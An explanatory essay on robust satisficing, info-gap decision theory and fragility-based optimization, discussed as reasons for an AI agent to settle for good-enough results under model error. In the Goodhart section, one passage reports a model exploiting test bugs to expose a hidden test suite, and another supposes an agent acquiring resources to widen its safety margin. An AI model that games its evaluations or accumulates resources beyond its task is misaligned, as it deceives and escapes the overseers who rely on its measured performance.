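# Robust satisficing and info-gap decision theory as reasons for an AI agent to aim at "good enough"

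## Why would an agent aim for less than the best it can find?

Robust satisficing is a decision rule for an agent that has reason to distrust its own model of the world. The agent sets the lowest result it will accept, then chooses the option that would still achieve at least that result under the widest range of error in the model. The best-known version is info-gap decision theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa. In the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, Ben-Haim traces the theory to his earlier work on mechanical reliability. Its central question, as he puts it, is roughly how wrong the data and models can be before the design stops being adequate. Researchers have since asked the same question in conservation, medicine, finance and homeland security.

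The usual standard of rational choice is to maximize expected utility. The agent weights the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. By that standard, it looks odd to settle for "good enough" when a better option is available. People can answer that looking for the best takes time and effort. That answer is weaker for an AI agent that searches quickly and with little effort, so such an agent needs another reason to aim for less than the best. The obvious candidate is that the agent may be wrong about which option is best.

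### Proxy value and true value

An agent ranks its possible actions by their proxy values. The proxy value of an action *a*, written V(*a*), is an estimate of its true value, which is how good the action really is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes two reasons these values differ in machine learning. First, developers write down an objective that only approximates what they want, because human goals are hard to express in mathematics. Second, training produces a system that only approximates that objective, because the model has limited capacity, learns from a finite sample, and stops training before it reaches the optimum.

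Estimation error counts against maximizing when it leads the agent to choose a plan that is worse than the alternatives. Suppose that ten plans are all truly worth 50 and that the agent's estimates are off by up to 10 points. The top-ranked plan may have an estimate of 60, but the agent loses nothing by choosing it, because no other plan is better. Now suppose that the estimates are accurate for ordinary plans, which are worth between 40 and 60, but that one odd plan has a proxy value of 100 and a true value of 10, because the proxy misses a harm of 90. A maximizer that finds this plan will choose it, and the more widely it searches, the more likely it is to find it. An agent that picked at random among the ordinary plans would get at least 40, four times as much.

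The odd plan illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimizes for it. Theorists often write the gap as an unknown amount c(*a*) of at least zero, so that the true value is V(*a*) − c(*a*). In June METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited bugs in its tests, in some cases by including code in intermediate submissions to expose a hidden test suite. METR estimated the model's time horizon (the length, in human working time, of tasks it completes 50% of the time) at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure robust.

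Maier and colleagues argue that under heavy optimization, the plausible default is for true value to fall, perhaps without limit, as proxy value rises, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They therefore call for a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Their claim about the default rests on a judgment, not a measurement, that the conditions for a milder outcome are narrow. One can doubt that judgment and still accept that a few large errors do most of their damage at the top of a ranking.

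An agent that settles for less is not necessarily safe. In the example, an agent that accepts any plan with a proxy value of 55 or more may still choose the odd plan, which has a proxy value of 100. The threshold excludes only plans with low proxy values. Aiming lower helps only if the agent has some way to account for the error in the proxy.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

An agent can take the error into account and still maximize. If it knows how likely its mistakes are, it can subtract the expected loss from each proxy value and choose the plan with the highest corrected value. For example, if it gave the odd plan an even chance of having its hidden loss of 90, it would lower that plan's value from 100 to 55 and prefer the best ordinary plan, at 60. The case for robust satisficing applies when the agent doesn't have these probabilities.

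In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which has known probabilities and which people can insure against, from "true uncertainty", which has no known probabilities and which he took to be the source of entrepreneurs' profits. The best-known classification, according to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), comes from a 1957 book by the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, an action may lead to any of several outcomes, each with a known probability. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful.

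In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard illustration of the difference between known and unknown risks. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People who have to draw a red ball typically prefer the first urn, where they know the chance of drawing red is one half.

Operations researchers and engineers now call uncertainty "deep" when no single probability distribution is justified or agreed. The encyclopedia definition that Mogensen and Thorstad quote covers two different situations. In one, analysts can list the possibilities but cannot rank them by likelihood, and in the other, they know only that they do not know. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, draw the important line between these two. They class Ellsberg's second urn as "ambiguity", because anyone can list all its possible contents. For them,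 real uncertainty begins when nobody can list the possible states of the world and their consequences in advance. Their example of real uncertainty, taken from the statistician Leonard Savage, is planning a picnic.

The boundary matters for an agent with a faulty proxy. If the hidden harm comes from a known list of side effects of unknown likelihood, the agent can at least check how each plan fares against every item on the list. But a method that measures error inside a model will presumably miss a side effect that nobody has thought of. Both situations are called deep uncertainty, but an argument that works for the urn example may not work for the picnic example.

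### Three meanings of satisficing

Herbert Simon described satisficing in a 1955 paper and named it a year later. As Artinger and colleagues describe it, the agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option it finds that meets that level. If it finds none within a fixed period, it adjusts the level and resumes the search. Used-car dealers behave in much this way. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that virtually all the dealers they studied online start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. The dealers don't need to know the distribution of offers to do this.

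Suppose an agent has three plans, A, B and C, with proxy values of 70, 100 and 85, and any value of at least 60 is good enough. If Simon's agent examines them in alphabetical order, it takes A and never looks at the rest. If B had come first, it would have taken B. The rule is meant to save effort, because Simon was writing about creatures with limited information and computing power. When an agent knows the odds, stopping at a threshold can be the optimal way to search. Mathematicians have shown this for the "secretary problem", in which an employer sees candidates in random order, cannot go back to an earlier one, and wants the best chance of hiring the best of them. The employer should look at about the first 37 percent without hiring, then take the first candidate who is better than all of those. Here the threshold is a way of maximizing, so it gives no reason to want less than the best.

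The philosopher Michael Slote used the word "satisficing" for a claim in ethics and the theory of rationality. He argued in the 1980s that an agent may choose an option that is merely good enough even when it knows of a better one and could have it just as easily. On his view, an agent that sees all three plans and recognizes that B is the best does nothing wrong by taking A. Philosophers have disputed whether such a choice can be rational without some further reason in its favor. The bigger problem for designing an agent is that Slote's claim only permits taking A, so an agent that takes B every time also complies with it.

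A robust satisficer compares all the options before choosing one, so the order in which it finds them doesn't affect its choice. Suppose that B's high score depends on an assumption that a modest error would invalidate, that A is so close to the target that a similar error would make it miss, and that C would still reach 60 after an error twice as large. The robust satisficer chooses C, although C is neither the first acceptable plan nor the one with the highest proxy value. The agent still maximizes, but it maximizes robustness, which info-gap theory defines as the largest error at which an option is still sure to meet its target.

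### Robust satisficing as a standard of rationality

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) states the position most ambitiously, proposing that robust satisficing should replace utility maximization as the standard of rational choice wherever probabilities are unknown. A robust satisficer decides what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that produces such an outcome under the widest range of future conditions, whereas a maximizer looks for the option with the highest expected utility. Someone saving for retirement, for example, might decide that $1 million is enough and choose the strategy that would yield it under the widest range of conditions, rather than the investments with the highest expected return.

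Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a student choosing a college. In the textbook method, the student weights each feature of a college by its importance, scores every college on every feature, and adds up the results. Almost all of these numbers are guesses. The student is seventeen and may lose interest in field biology, the best professor may leave, and nobody can put a sensible probability on getting along with a roommate. Schwartz and colleagues suggest asking instead how much could go wrong at each college before the choice became a bad one. If Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them and still satisfy the student. They maintain that this comparison involves no judgment of probability. That is not obvious, because having three biologists makes Brown a safer choice only if they are unlikely to leave together, which is itself a judgment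 of probability. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a more general worry of this kind about robust satisficing.

The proposal differs from Simon's in appealing to missing probabilities rather than to the reasoner's limited capacity. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a normative standard, which tells any reasoner how it ought to decide, from prescriptive advice, which helps reasoners who cannot live up to the standard. They read Simon as giving advice, on the view that an ideal human with unlimited capacity should maximize and the rest of us should do what we can. Their own claim is meant to be normative. If the world does not supply the probabilities, no amount of computing power will produce them, so even an ideal reasoner must decide without them. This makes the proposal interesting for AI, because faster machines weaken Simon's reason for satisficing but not this one.

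Much then depends on how often the probabilities really are missing. A ten-year-old fan and an expert in baseball statistics may both give the New York Yankees a 25 percent chance of winning the World Series, but the expert's number means more. Even the probabilities for a throw of dice look uncertain if one inspects the table closely enough. Schwartz and colleagues therefore ask whether the number someone attaches to an outcome would mean anything, and whether more information could fully settle what it means. They concede that where finding out is merely too much trouble, robust satisficing is only prescriptive advice. That weaker case might apply more often to an AI agent with a great deal of data and time to study it than to a student.

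They also make a more modest suggestion, which covers some cases where probabilities are available. Often several options are all excellent and nobody can tell which is best, a situation decision analysts call a flat maximum. The options may still differ a good deal in how well they hold up when things go wrong, and choosing the sturdiest gives up little or no expected value. A convinced maximizer could accept that, but the disagreement starts when the sturdier option also looks worse on the best available estimate, as C looks worse than B.

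The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), objected that info-gap theory measures robustness only near an estimate, so it cannot do what the proposal uses it for, which is to find the option that succeeds under the widest range of conditions. He also complained that the proposal takes the "good enough" outcome as given, although deciding what counts as good enough is the hard part.

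AI safety researchers already have a rival rule for agents that should not maximize. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015, starts from a base distribution γ over actions that its designers regard as ordinarily safe, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks those actions by proxy value and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), this limits the agent's expected cost to a fixed multiple of the cost of acting on γ alone.

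Both rules offer a reason for bounded ambition, meaning that an agent stops pushing for more once it has reached a stated level. The quantilizer's reason is only as good as its stock of safe actions. Robust satisficing needs no such stock, but it needs a target, a best estimate and a way of measuring error, so it is debatable whether it offers the sounder reason. It also may not bound ambition. A robust satisficer is indifferent to how far a result exceeds the target, but it prefers plans that can absorb more error, so it might keep acquiring resources to widen that margin.

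## How does info-gap theory measure robustness?

Info-gap theory grew out of the study of mechanical reliability. The Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* lists this as the third of four stages, after the assay of material (working out what a sample contains) and mechanical systems, and before a general theory of decision, which Ben-Haim set out in a 2001 book. Engineers had traditionally studied reliability by estimating the probability that a design will do its job. But much of the uncertainty in mechanical systems comes from new materials, unfamiliar environments and small flaws in shape. An engineer can write down a probability distribution for these, but verifying it may be arduous, according to the Technion's *Mechanical Reliability*. Ben-Haim therefore used no probabilities in his 1996 book on mechanical reliability and measured tolerance for error instead.

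Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) begins with a beam supported at each end. The engineer expects a uniform load of φ̃ newtons per metre but doesn't know how far the true load differs from this at any point. The beam fails if the bending moment anywhere along it exceeds a critical value M. Among loads that stay within α of the expected one, the most dangerous is heavier by α along the whole length L and produces a bending moment of (φ̃ + α)L²/8 at the middle. Setting this moment equal to M and solving for α gives a robustness of 8M/L² − φ̃.

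For a beam 4 metres long, with an expected load of 1,000 newtons per metre and a critical moment of 5,000 newton-metres, the robustness is 1,500 newtons per metre. The beam holds as long as the load at every point is within 1,500 newtons per metre of the expected value, however unevenly the load varies. If the error is larger, the beam may fail. The engineer can calculate this figure without estimating how likely any particular load is.

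### The three inputs

Every info-gap analysis needs the three things that the beam calculation used. One is a model of results, R(*a*, *u*), which gives the result of action *a* if the unknown quantity *u* takes a particular value. For the beam, this is the formula for the bending moment. Another is a target *r*, the lowest result the decision-maker accepts (or the highest, when the result is something like stress that ought to stay low). The remaining input is the info-gap model, a family of sets U(α) that contain the possible values of *u* at each horizon of uncertainty α. Robustness combines them:

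α̂(*a*, *r*) = the largest α for which R(*a*, *u*) ≥ *r* for every *u* in U(α).

To calculate robustness, the analyst starts at α = 0, where the only possibility is the best estimate, and enlarges the set step by step, each time finding the worst result that action *a* could give anywhere in the set. The robustness is the horizon α at which that worst result falls exactly to the target. If the action misses the target even on the best estimate, its robustness is zero. Because the calculation is based on worst cases, Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, classes the rule as a form of maximin, which picks the option whose worst case is best.

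The sets must satisfy two axioms. Contraction requires that U(0) contain only the best estimate. Nesting requires that U(α) lie inside U(α′) whenever α is smaller than α′, so a larger horizon never removes a possibility. Nesting ensures that an action that fails at some horizon also fails at every larger one, so a single boundary separates the horizons at which it succeeds from those at which it fails.

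*Set-Models of Information-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 1999) included two further axioms, though Ben-Haim already treated nesting as the basic one. Translation let the analyst move a set to a new best estimate without changing its shape, and linear expansion made the set grow in proportion to α. By the time of *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001), he accepted sets that grow in other ways, and his later work attributes only nesting and contraction to all info-gap models.

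Besides numbers, a set can contain the possible shapes of a missile's outer casing or the possible force profiles of an earthquake, as in the 1999 paper. It can also contain probability distributions, which helps when an analyst has an estimated distribution of financial losses but distrusts its tail. In each case, the analyst doesn't know which member of the set is the true one or how large the set must be to include it. The theory therefore defines a worst case at each horizon but no overall worst case.

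Ben-Haim proved that, for a broad class of info-gap models, no single rule for converting α into a probability, such as treating a horizon of 2 as 95 percent confidence, can hold for every best estimate. Suppose that every set with a horizon of 1 had the same probability, whatever the best estimate. A thousand such sets could be placed without overlapping, and since their probabilities could not add up to more than 1, each would have a probability of at most one in a thousand. The same reasoning works for a million sets or more, so the probability would have to be zero, as it would for a horizon of 2 or 200. But the sets grow without limit, and a large enough one would have to contain the truth with a probability above zero.

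The proof doesn't rule out a weaker link to probability. Around one fixed estimate, a larger set is at least as likely to contain the truth as a smaller set inside it. The theory gives no way to tell how much more likely, so an option with a robustness of 6 isn't necessarily three times as safe as one with a robustness of 2.

Machine-learning researchers have adopted similar measures. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) includes a rule that picks the action with the largest "critical radius" within which the target is still met. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) presents a method for finding the solution that can be altered the most before it misses the target.

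### Two actions, two ways to measure error

Suppose an agent can take action A, which has a proxy value V of 100, or action B, which has a proxy value of 80. The actions' true values are unknown, and the proxy values are the best estimates of them. A maximizer takes A.

The simplest info-gap model uses absolute error. At horizon α, each true value may lie up to α points above or below its proxy value. The worst case for an action is V − α, so its robustness is V − *r*. If the target is 50, A meets it despite an error of up to 50 points, and B despite an error of up to 30. A is more robust at every target below 100, because subtracting the same target from both proxy values doesn't change their order. An agent that considers all its estimates equally error-prone therefore chooses as a maximizer would, however large the errors might be, as long as some action can beat the target.

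The second model scales the error by a weight *w*(*a*), which is larger for actions whose estimates deserve less trust. Let A have a weight of 20 and B a weight of 5. A might be a novel plan with little data behind it and B a familiar one. At a horizon of 1, A's true value may lie anywhere from 80 to 120 and B's from 75 to 85. At a horizon of 2, the ranges are 60 to 140 and 70 to 90, so B already has the better worst case. In general the worst case at horizon α is V − α·*w*. Setting this equal to the target and solving for α gives

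α̂ = (V − *r*)/*w*

or zero if V is below *r*. The robustness is the margin between the prediction and the target, measured in units of the action's own error weight.

| Target *r* | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 16 | B |
| 50 | 2.5 | 6 | B |
| 73.3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | tie |
| 75 | 1.25 | 1 | A |
| 80 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | neither |

The weights represent only the agent's claim that A's estimate is four times as error-prone as B's. They don't limit how large either error can be. Doubling both weights would halve every robustness in the table without changing the preferred action in any row, but a different ratio could change it.

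Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, derives the same formula for a manufacturer that knows its selling price but not its exact production costs. The manufacturer has an estimated cost for each production volume and a known envelope that describes how the possible error changes with volume. Robustness is the amount by which estimated profit exceeds the profit demanded, divided by the width of the envelope at that volume. The actions here are production volumes, and the error weight depends on the volume chosen.

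An envelope can also vary within a single action. On the 4-metre beam, suppose the expected load and its possible error both follow a sine curve, greatest at the middle and zero at the ends. The same method now gives a robustness of about 2,080 newtons per metre at the middle, up from 1,500. Robustness rises because the engineer now has reason to rule out heavy loads near the ends, although the beam's strength is unchanged.

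### When the ranking reverses

A and B are equally robust when (100 − *r*)/20 = (80 − *r*)/5, which gives a target of about 73.3. The agent should choose B if its target is lower than that and A if it is higher. On a graph of robustness against the target, each action is a downward-sloping line, and the two lines cross at that point.

Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, proves for a class of linear models that two robustness curves cross at a positive robustness exactly when the option with the better estimate is also more sensitive to error. If A had a proxy value of 100 and a weight of 5, while B kept its proxy value of 80 and weight of 5, A would be at least as robust at every target. Robust satisficing therefore departs from maximizing only when the more promising option is also the less reliable one. The odd plan with a high proxy value and a hidden harm was such an option, but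 the agent would have had to know that the plan's estimate deserved a large weight.

Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma, because new designs often promise more but are less well understood. In *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2016), an engineer drills a hole in a plate under load and has to decide whether to polish it. The hole concentrates stress at its edge, and the engineer wants the concentration factor to stay below some limit. An unpolished hole should be perfectly round, with a factor of 2.0, but drilling may leave fine blemishes that concentrate stress heavily. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly off-round, with a predicted factor of 2.9. An engineer who trusts the predictions would therefore leave the hole unpolished. But the robustness curves cross at a factor of about 3.3, so the engineer should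 polish only if the limit is higher than that. *Info-Gap Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2025) describes the same dilemma in public policy, where a promising new program competes with a familiar one.

Ben-Haim has also used crossing curves to explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn experiment. In the version in his *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020), one urn holds 51 black and 49 white balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Most people draw from the known urn when black wins $1,000, and also when white wins. An expected-utility maximizer who strictly prefers the known urn when black wins must think the other urn holds more than 49 white balls, and so should switch to it when white wins.

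Ben-Haim explains this by assuming that people allow for a larger percentage error in their estimate for the unknown urn. Suppose they guess that it holds equal numbers of each color and allow for twice the percentage error there. For the bet on white, the curves then cross at a robustness of about 0.02. Anyone who wants the choice to hold up under an error of more than 2 percent in the known urn's odds will stay with the known urn. The explanation fits what people do, but Ben-Haim has to assume the extra distrust of the unknown urn, and its size doesn't come from the theory.

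### Why the theory favors modest targets

Two general results support aiming lower. The first is that robustness falls as the target rises. Ben-Haim proved this for any reward that varies smoothly enough with the unknown quantity, and called it a "gambler's theorem" because the decision-maker must choose how much security to give up for a higher reward. Gaining one unit of robustness requires lowering the target by 20 points with A but only 5 with B. Lowering the target from 75 to 50 raises A's robustness from 1.25 to 2.5 and B's from 1 to 6. Lower targets thus favor actions with reliable estimates.

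The second result is that an action has zero robustness for the outcome the model predicts for it. A has a robustness of 0 at a target of 100, and B has the same at a target of 80. If an agent insists on 100, only A could deliver it, and the smallest unfavorable error makes A fall short. Ben-Haim concludes that when models may be badly wrong, their predictions are a poor basis for choosing between designs. The zero-robustness result doesn't apply to an action whose outcome is independent of the unknown quantity, since its weight is zero and it delivers what the model predicts at every horizon.

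This is a good argument against requiring the predicted result, but a weaker one against choosing the action with the best prediction. The predicted results of A and B both have zero robustness, so that can't be a reason to prefer B. A maximizer who picks A may also expect to get less than 100 and still think A is the better bet. The case for B depends on the different slopes of the two curves, which come from the error weights.

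Neither result determines how modest the target should be. Robustness keeps rising as the target falls, and B's reaches 16 at a target of zero, which requires no reward at all. Ben-Haim doesn't think the decision-maker must fix the target in advance. They can first draw the curve, see how much robustness they would lose by demanding more reward, and then choose a target. Because that choice remains free, robustness alone doesn't give a unique ranking of actions, as Ben-Haim acknowledges.

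The curve can also support an ambitious target. In one version of the manufacturer's problem, he plots the greatest robustness available at each level of demanded profit. With his numbers, raising the demand from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts robustness from 6 to 3.5 (in units of the basic profit margin per item), whereas raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 reduces robustness by only about 0.06. He remarks that a manufacturer willing to accept such low robustness might as well demand a very large profit. A modest target is safer, but where the curve is nearly flat, the trade-off gives little reason to settle for one.

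### Opportuneness

In the example, A's true value could lie above 100 as easily as below it, but robustness depends only on the unfavorable half of each set. Info-gap theory measures the favorable half with a second function, opportuneness. The decision-maker names a windfall, a result better than the model predicts, and finds the smallest horizon at which the action could deliver it. For A and B, this horizon is the windfall minus the proxy value, divided by the error weight. A windfall of 120 becomes possible for A at a horizon of 1 and for B only at a horizon of 8. A smaller horizon is better here because a slighter favorable surprise would be enough.

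The two measures conflict at a target of 50, where B is more robust and A more opportune, but both favor A at a target of 75. Ben-Haim expects most decision-makers to rank actions by robustness and use opportuneness for finer choices between them. This priority matters because a large error weight lowers an action's robustness but makes a windfall easier to reach. An agent that ranked its actions by opportuneness alone would therefore tend to favor the ones it understood least.

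## How does operations research formulate robust satisficing?

Info-gap robustness measures how large an error must be before an action can miss its target, but not how badly the action then misses. Operations researchers, who plan things like inventories, delivery routes and investments, have developed a second form of robust satisficing that does measure the size of the miss. In *Robust Satisficing*, Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) take the general idea from Schwartz and colleagues. They start from an estimated probability distribution and ask what happens if it is wrong, whereas info-gap theory can do without probabilities. Most of this work deals with costs, so lower results are better and the target τ is an upper limit.

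### The model

A company that plans its stock weekly may have one year of sales records, or 52 observations. The simplest method is to treat every record as equally likely, calculate the expected cost of each decision, and choose the cheapest. The company should expect to pay more than this estimate, because choosing the lowest estimate favors decisions that happened to suit those 52 weeks. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Demand may also have changed since the company collected its data.

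Long and colleagues therefore accept a somewhat higher estimated cost in return for protection against errors in the distribution. Their model selects the action *a* with the smallest *k* (zero or more) for which

expected cost of *a* under P ≤ τ + *k* · distance(P, P̂), for every distribution P.

Here P̂ is the estimated distribution, and an action's fragility is the smallest *k* for which the inequality holds for every distribution over the possible outcomes. The inequality allows a larger overrun for distributions farther from P̂. For example, if the target is $100 and an action has a fragility of 4, its expected cost is at most $120 when the true distribution is at a distance of 5 from P̂. If the estimate is exactly right, the distance is zero and no overrun is allowed, so an action whose expected cost under P̂ exceeds the target has infinite fragility.

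The distance is usually the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the estimated demand is equally likely to be 100 or 120 units, while the true demand is equally likely to be 110 or 120. Half of the probability has to move by 10 units, so the distance is 5.

The formula could use other distances, such as the common Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. This divergence becomes infinite if the true distribution includes an outcome that the estimate treats as impossible, and the guarantee then sets no limit on how far the result can miss the target. With only 52 records, most possible levels of demand will be missing from the estimate, which is one reason Long and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance. *Robust Satisficing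 Ensemble* (2026), which combines several predictive models, can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence safely because it assumes a fixed list of labels and gives each a positive probability.

### Setting the target

The user sets the target τ by deciding how much estimated performance to give up relative to the estimated optimum, which is the lowest expected cost that any action achieves on the estimated distribution. The target cannot be lower than this optimum, because no action would meet it even on the estimated distribution. If the target equals the optimum, only the actions that look best on the data remain, and the model can only break ties among them. A user can state the target as a ratio to the optimum. In an example about where to put a service hub, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) accept a cost 4 percent above the estimated optimum in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*.

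Sim, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, suggest a way to choose the size of this loss when the results are rewards. The user takes the standard deviation of the reward from the action that looks best on the data, divides it by the square root of the number of records, and lowers the target by a multiple of the result. With 100 records and a standard deviation of 20, a multiple of 1 lowers the target by 2. The accepted loss shrinks as data accumulate, but the user must still choose the multiple.

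Sim and colleagues also study convex problems, where the user can blend any two decisions. They show that if the user moves the target halfway from the estimated optimum to the best result that a decision can guarantee, the smallest achievable fragility falls by at least half.

### Where fragility and info-gap robustness disagree

Suppose the world has two possible states, good and bad, and the estimated chance of the bad state is 0.1. Action A costs 0 in the good state and 100 in the bad state, for an expected cost of 10. Action B costs 15 in the good state and 35 in the bad state, for an expected cost of 17. The target is an expected cost of at most 18. The distance between two distributions is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With only two states, this is the size of the change in the chance of the bad state.

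If the chance of the bad state is *p*, A has an expected cost of 100*p* and B of 15 + 20*p*. A meets the target until *p* rises by 0.08, to 0.18, and B until *p* rises by 0.05, to 0.15. An info-gap analysis that measures error by the change in *p* therefore ranks A first.

To find the fragilities, let *d* be the rise in *p*. A exceeds the target by 100*d* − 8, or 100 − 8/*d* per unit of distance. B exceeds it by 20*d* − 1, or 20 − 1/*d* per unit. Both ratios are highest when *d* is at its maximum of 0.9, where the bad state is certain. A's fragility is therefore about 91.1 and B's about 18.9, so Long and colleagues' model selects B.

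The rankings differ because robustness depends on the point at which an action first misses the target, while fragility depends on how badly it misses past that point. If the true chance is 0.16, A meets the target and B misses it by 0.2. If the true chance is 0.3, A misses by 12 and B by 3.

| Target τ | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Info-gap choice | Fragility of A | Fragility of B | Least fragile |
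|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.05 | 0 | A | 94.4 | infinite | A |
| 17 | 0.07 | 0 | A | 92.2 | 20 | B |
| 18 | 0.08 | 0.05 | A | 91.1 | 18.9 | B |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | B | 88.9 | 16.7 | B |

The two rules choose different actions only for targets from 17, B's predicted cost, up to 18.75. Below 17, B misses the target even if the estimate is correct. Above 18.75, B is also the more robust action. At exactly 17, B has no robustness, but it still has the lower fragility because it misses the target by only a small amount.

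Which ranking is better depends on what happens when the result misses the target. A beam that exceeds its critical bending moment breaks, so an engineer cares about the first miss. A company that exceeds its budget by 0.2 may lose little more than 0.2, so it has reason to care about the size of the overrun. But fragility can give a lot of weight to remote possibilities. At a target of 18, both fragilities come from the case where the bad state is certain, although its estimated chance is only 0.1. If the analyst ruled out chances above 0.3, the fragilities would fall to 60 and 15. B would still be less fragile as long as the analyst allowed for chances above 0.1875, where B's expected cost falls below A's.

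Some operations researchers also use the first-miss criterion. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes work in which the analyst fixes a target and looks for the largest set of possibilities within which a decision still meets it. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) presents a version that maximizes the Wasserstein radius while keeping the cost tolerable. Both methods measure robustness as info-gap theory does, so approaches differ by the measure they use rather than by academic field.

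### Checking every distribution

Long and colleagues show that, under the Wasserstein distance, the analyst can test infinitely many distributions by going through the records. For each record, the analyst finds the outcome with the highest cost after subtracting *k* for every unit of distance from that record. The action passes if the average of these adjusted costs is no higher than τ.

The two-state example illustrates this with ten records, nine good and one bad, and states one unit apart. If B has a *k* of 18.9, moving a good record to the bad state raises its cost from 15 to 35, but subtracting 18.9 leaves 16.1. The bad record stays at 35. The average of nine costs of 16.1 and one of 35 is about 18, which is the target. A smaller *k* would push the average above it.

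This makes some large problems manageable. Long and colleagues look for the quickest route through a network of 1,000 links whose travel times are uncertain by up to 10 units. Their method needs to solve about 20 ordinary shortest-path problems to reach an accuracy of 0.00001, while the corresponding distributionally robust method needs to solve 1,001.

### What the axioms require

Long and colleagues justify fragility by listing five properties that such a measure should have. Each concerns the overrun, meaning the cost minus the target:

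- **Monotonicity:** if one action's overrun is at least as large as another's in every outcome, its fragility is at least as high.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every overrun by the same number multiplies the fragility by that number. Counting in cents instead of dollars therefore doesn't change the ranking.
- **Subadditivity:** the fragility of two combined overruns is no greater than the sum of their separate fragilities.
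- **Pro-robustness:** an action that cannot miss the target has a fragility of zero.
- **Anti-fragility:** an action that misses the target on the estimated distribution has infinite fragility.

The first three are also among the standard axioms for "coherent" measures of financial risk. Another of those axioms, which fragility doesn't satisfy, is that adding a cost of 1 in every state raises the measured risk by exactly 1. If B costs 1 more in both states, its fragility rises from 18.9 to 20. If B costs any more than that, its expected cost exceeds 18 and its fragility becomes infinite.

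Subadditivity expresses a preference for spreading risk. Long and colleagues apply their model to an investor who wants a certain average return and a limit on average losses in the worst cases. Among the portfolios that meet both requirements on past data, the least fragile under the distance they use is the one whose largest holding is smallest. If an equal split among all the stocks meets the requirements, the investor should choose it. With a more ambitious target, the investor diversifies less.

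Different distances give different measures that all satisfy the five axioms, so someone who accepts every axiom could still disagree with Long and colleagues about which action is least fragile. Under some technical conditions, every measure that satisfies the axioms corresponds to some distance.

### Fixing a radius instead of a target

Distributionally robust optimization, an older and more widely used method, starts from the same estimated distribution, but the user fixes a radius *r*. The method selects the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost over all distributions within *r* of the estimate. In the two-state example, the worst-case expected cost is 10 + 100*r* for A and 17 + 20*r* for B, so the method selects A if *r* is less than 0.0875 and B if it is more. If the true distribution lies within the radius, the user knows an upper bound on the action's expected cost. The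 method isn't designed to limit the expected cost for distributions outside the radius.

The radius is hard to choose. Statisticians have formulas for a radius likely to contain the true distribution, but these include constants that are hard to estimate, and the resulting radii tend to be too large to be useful. Analysts therefore usually test several radii on held-out data, which works poorly when data is scarce. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) also cites the difficulty of choosing and interpreting a radius as a reason for the newer model.

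Long and colleagues argue that a target is easier to state because it is in the same units as the cost. Sim and colleagues cite a survey of 74 executive MBA students in which over 90 percent said their companies set profit targets in every accounting period. Managers are therefore probably used to targets, though a profit target may be a goal rather than the least a company would accept.

Setting the target equal to the cost guaranteed at a given radius doesn't make the two methods select the same option. With a radius of 0.08, distributionally robust optimization selects A and guarantees an expected cost of at most 18. Robust satisficing with a target of 18 selects B. At the edge of the radius, B costs 18.6, slightly more than A, but if the chance of the bad state is really 0.5, B costs 25 and A costs 50. Long and colleagues say their model generally allows some extra loss within the radius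 to limit more severe losses beyond it.

They illustrate the contrast with a stocking problem. Suppose a retailer has ten shops, each of which may need up to 10 units, and the estimated demand is zero. A unit costs 1 if ordered in advance and 2 in an emergency. An older kind of robust optimization uses individual patterns of demand instead of distributions, and protects against every pattern that totals up to *r* units. Under this method, the retailer should order nothing for any *r* up to 40, because in the worst pattern the demand falls where advance stock helps least. Under robust satisficing with a target of 20, the retailer should order 2 units for each shop. This has a fragility of 1.6, compared with 1.8 for ordering nothing.

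### Are these different rules?

Long and colleagues say that the two approaches generally have different families of solutions. Wang, Ran and colleagues (2025) narrow that claim in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*. They prove that with the Wasserstein distance and a convex objective, the two approaches have the same family of solutions. For a given target in robust satisficing, there is a radius in distributionally robust optimization that leads to the same decision.

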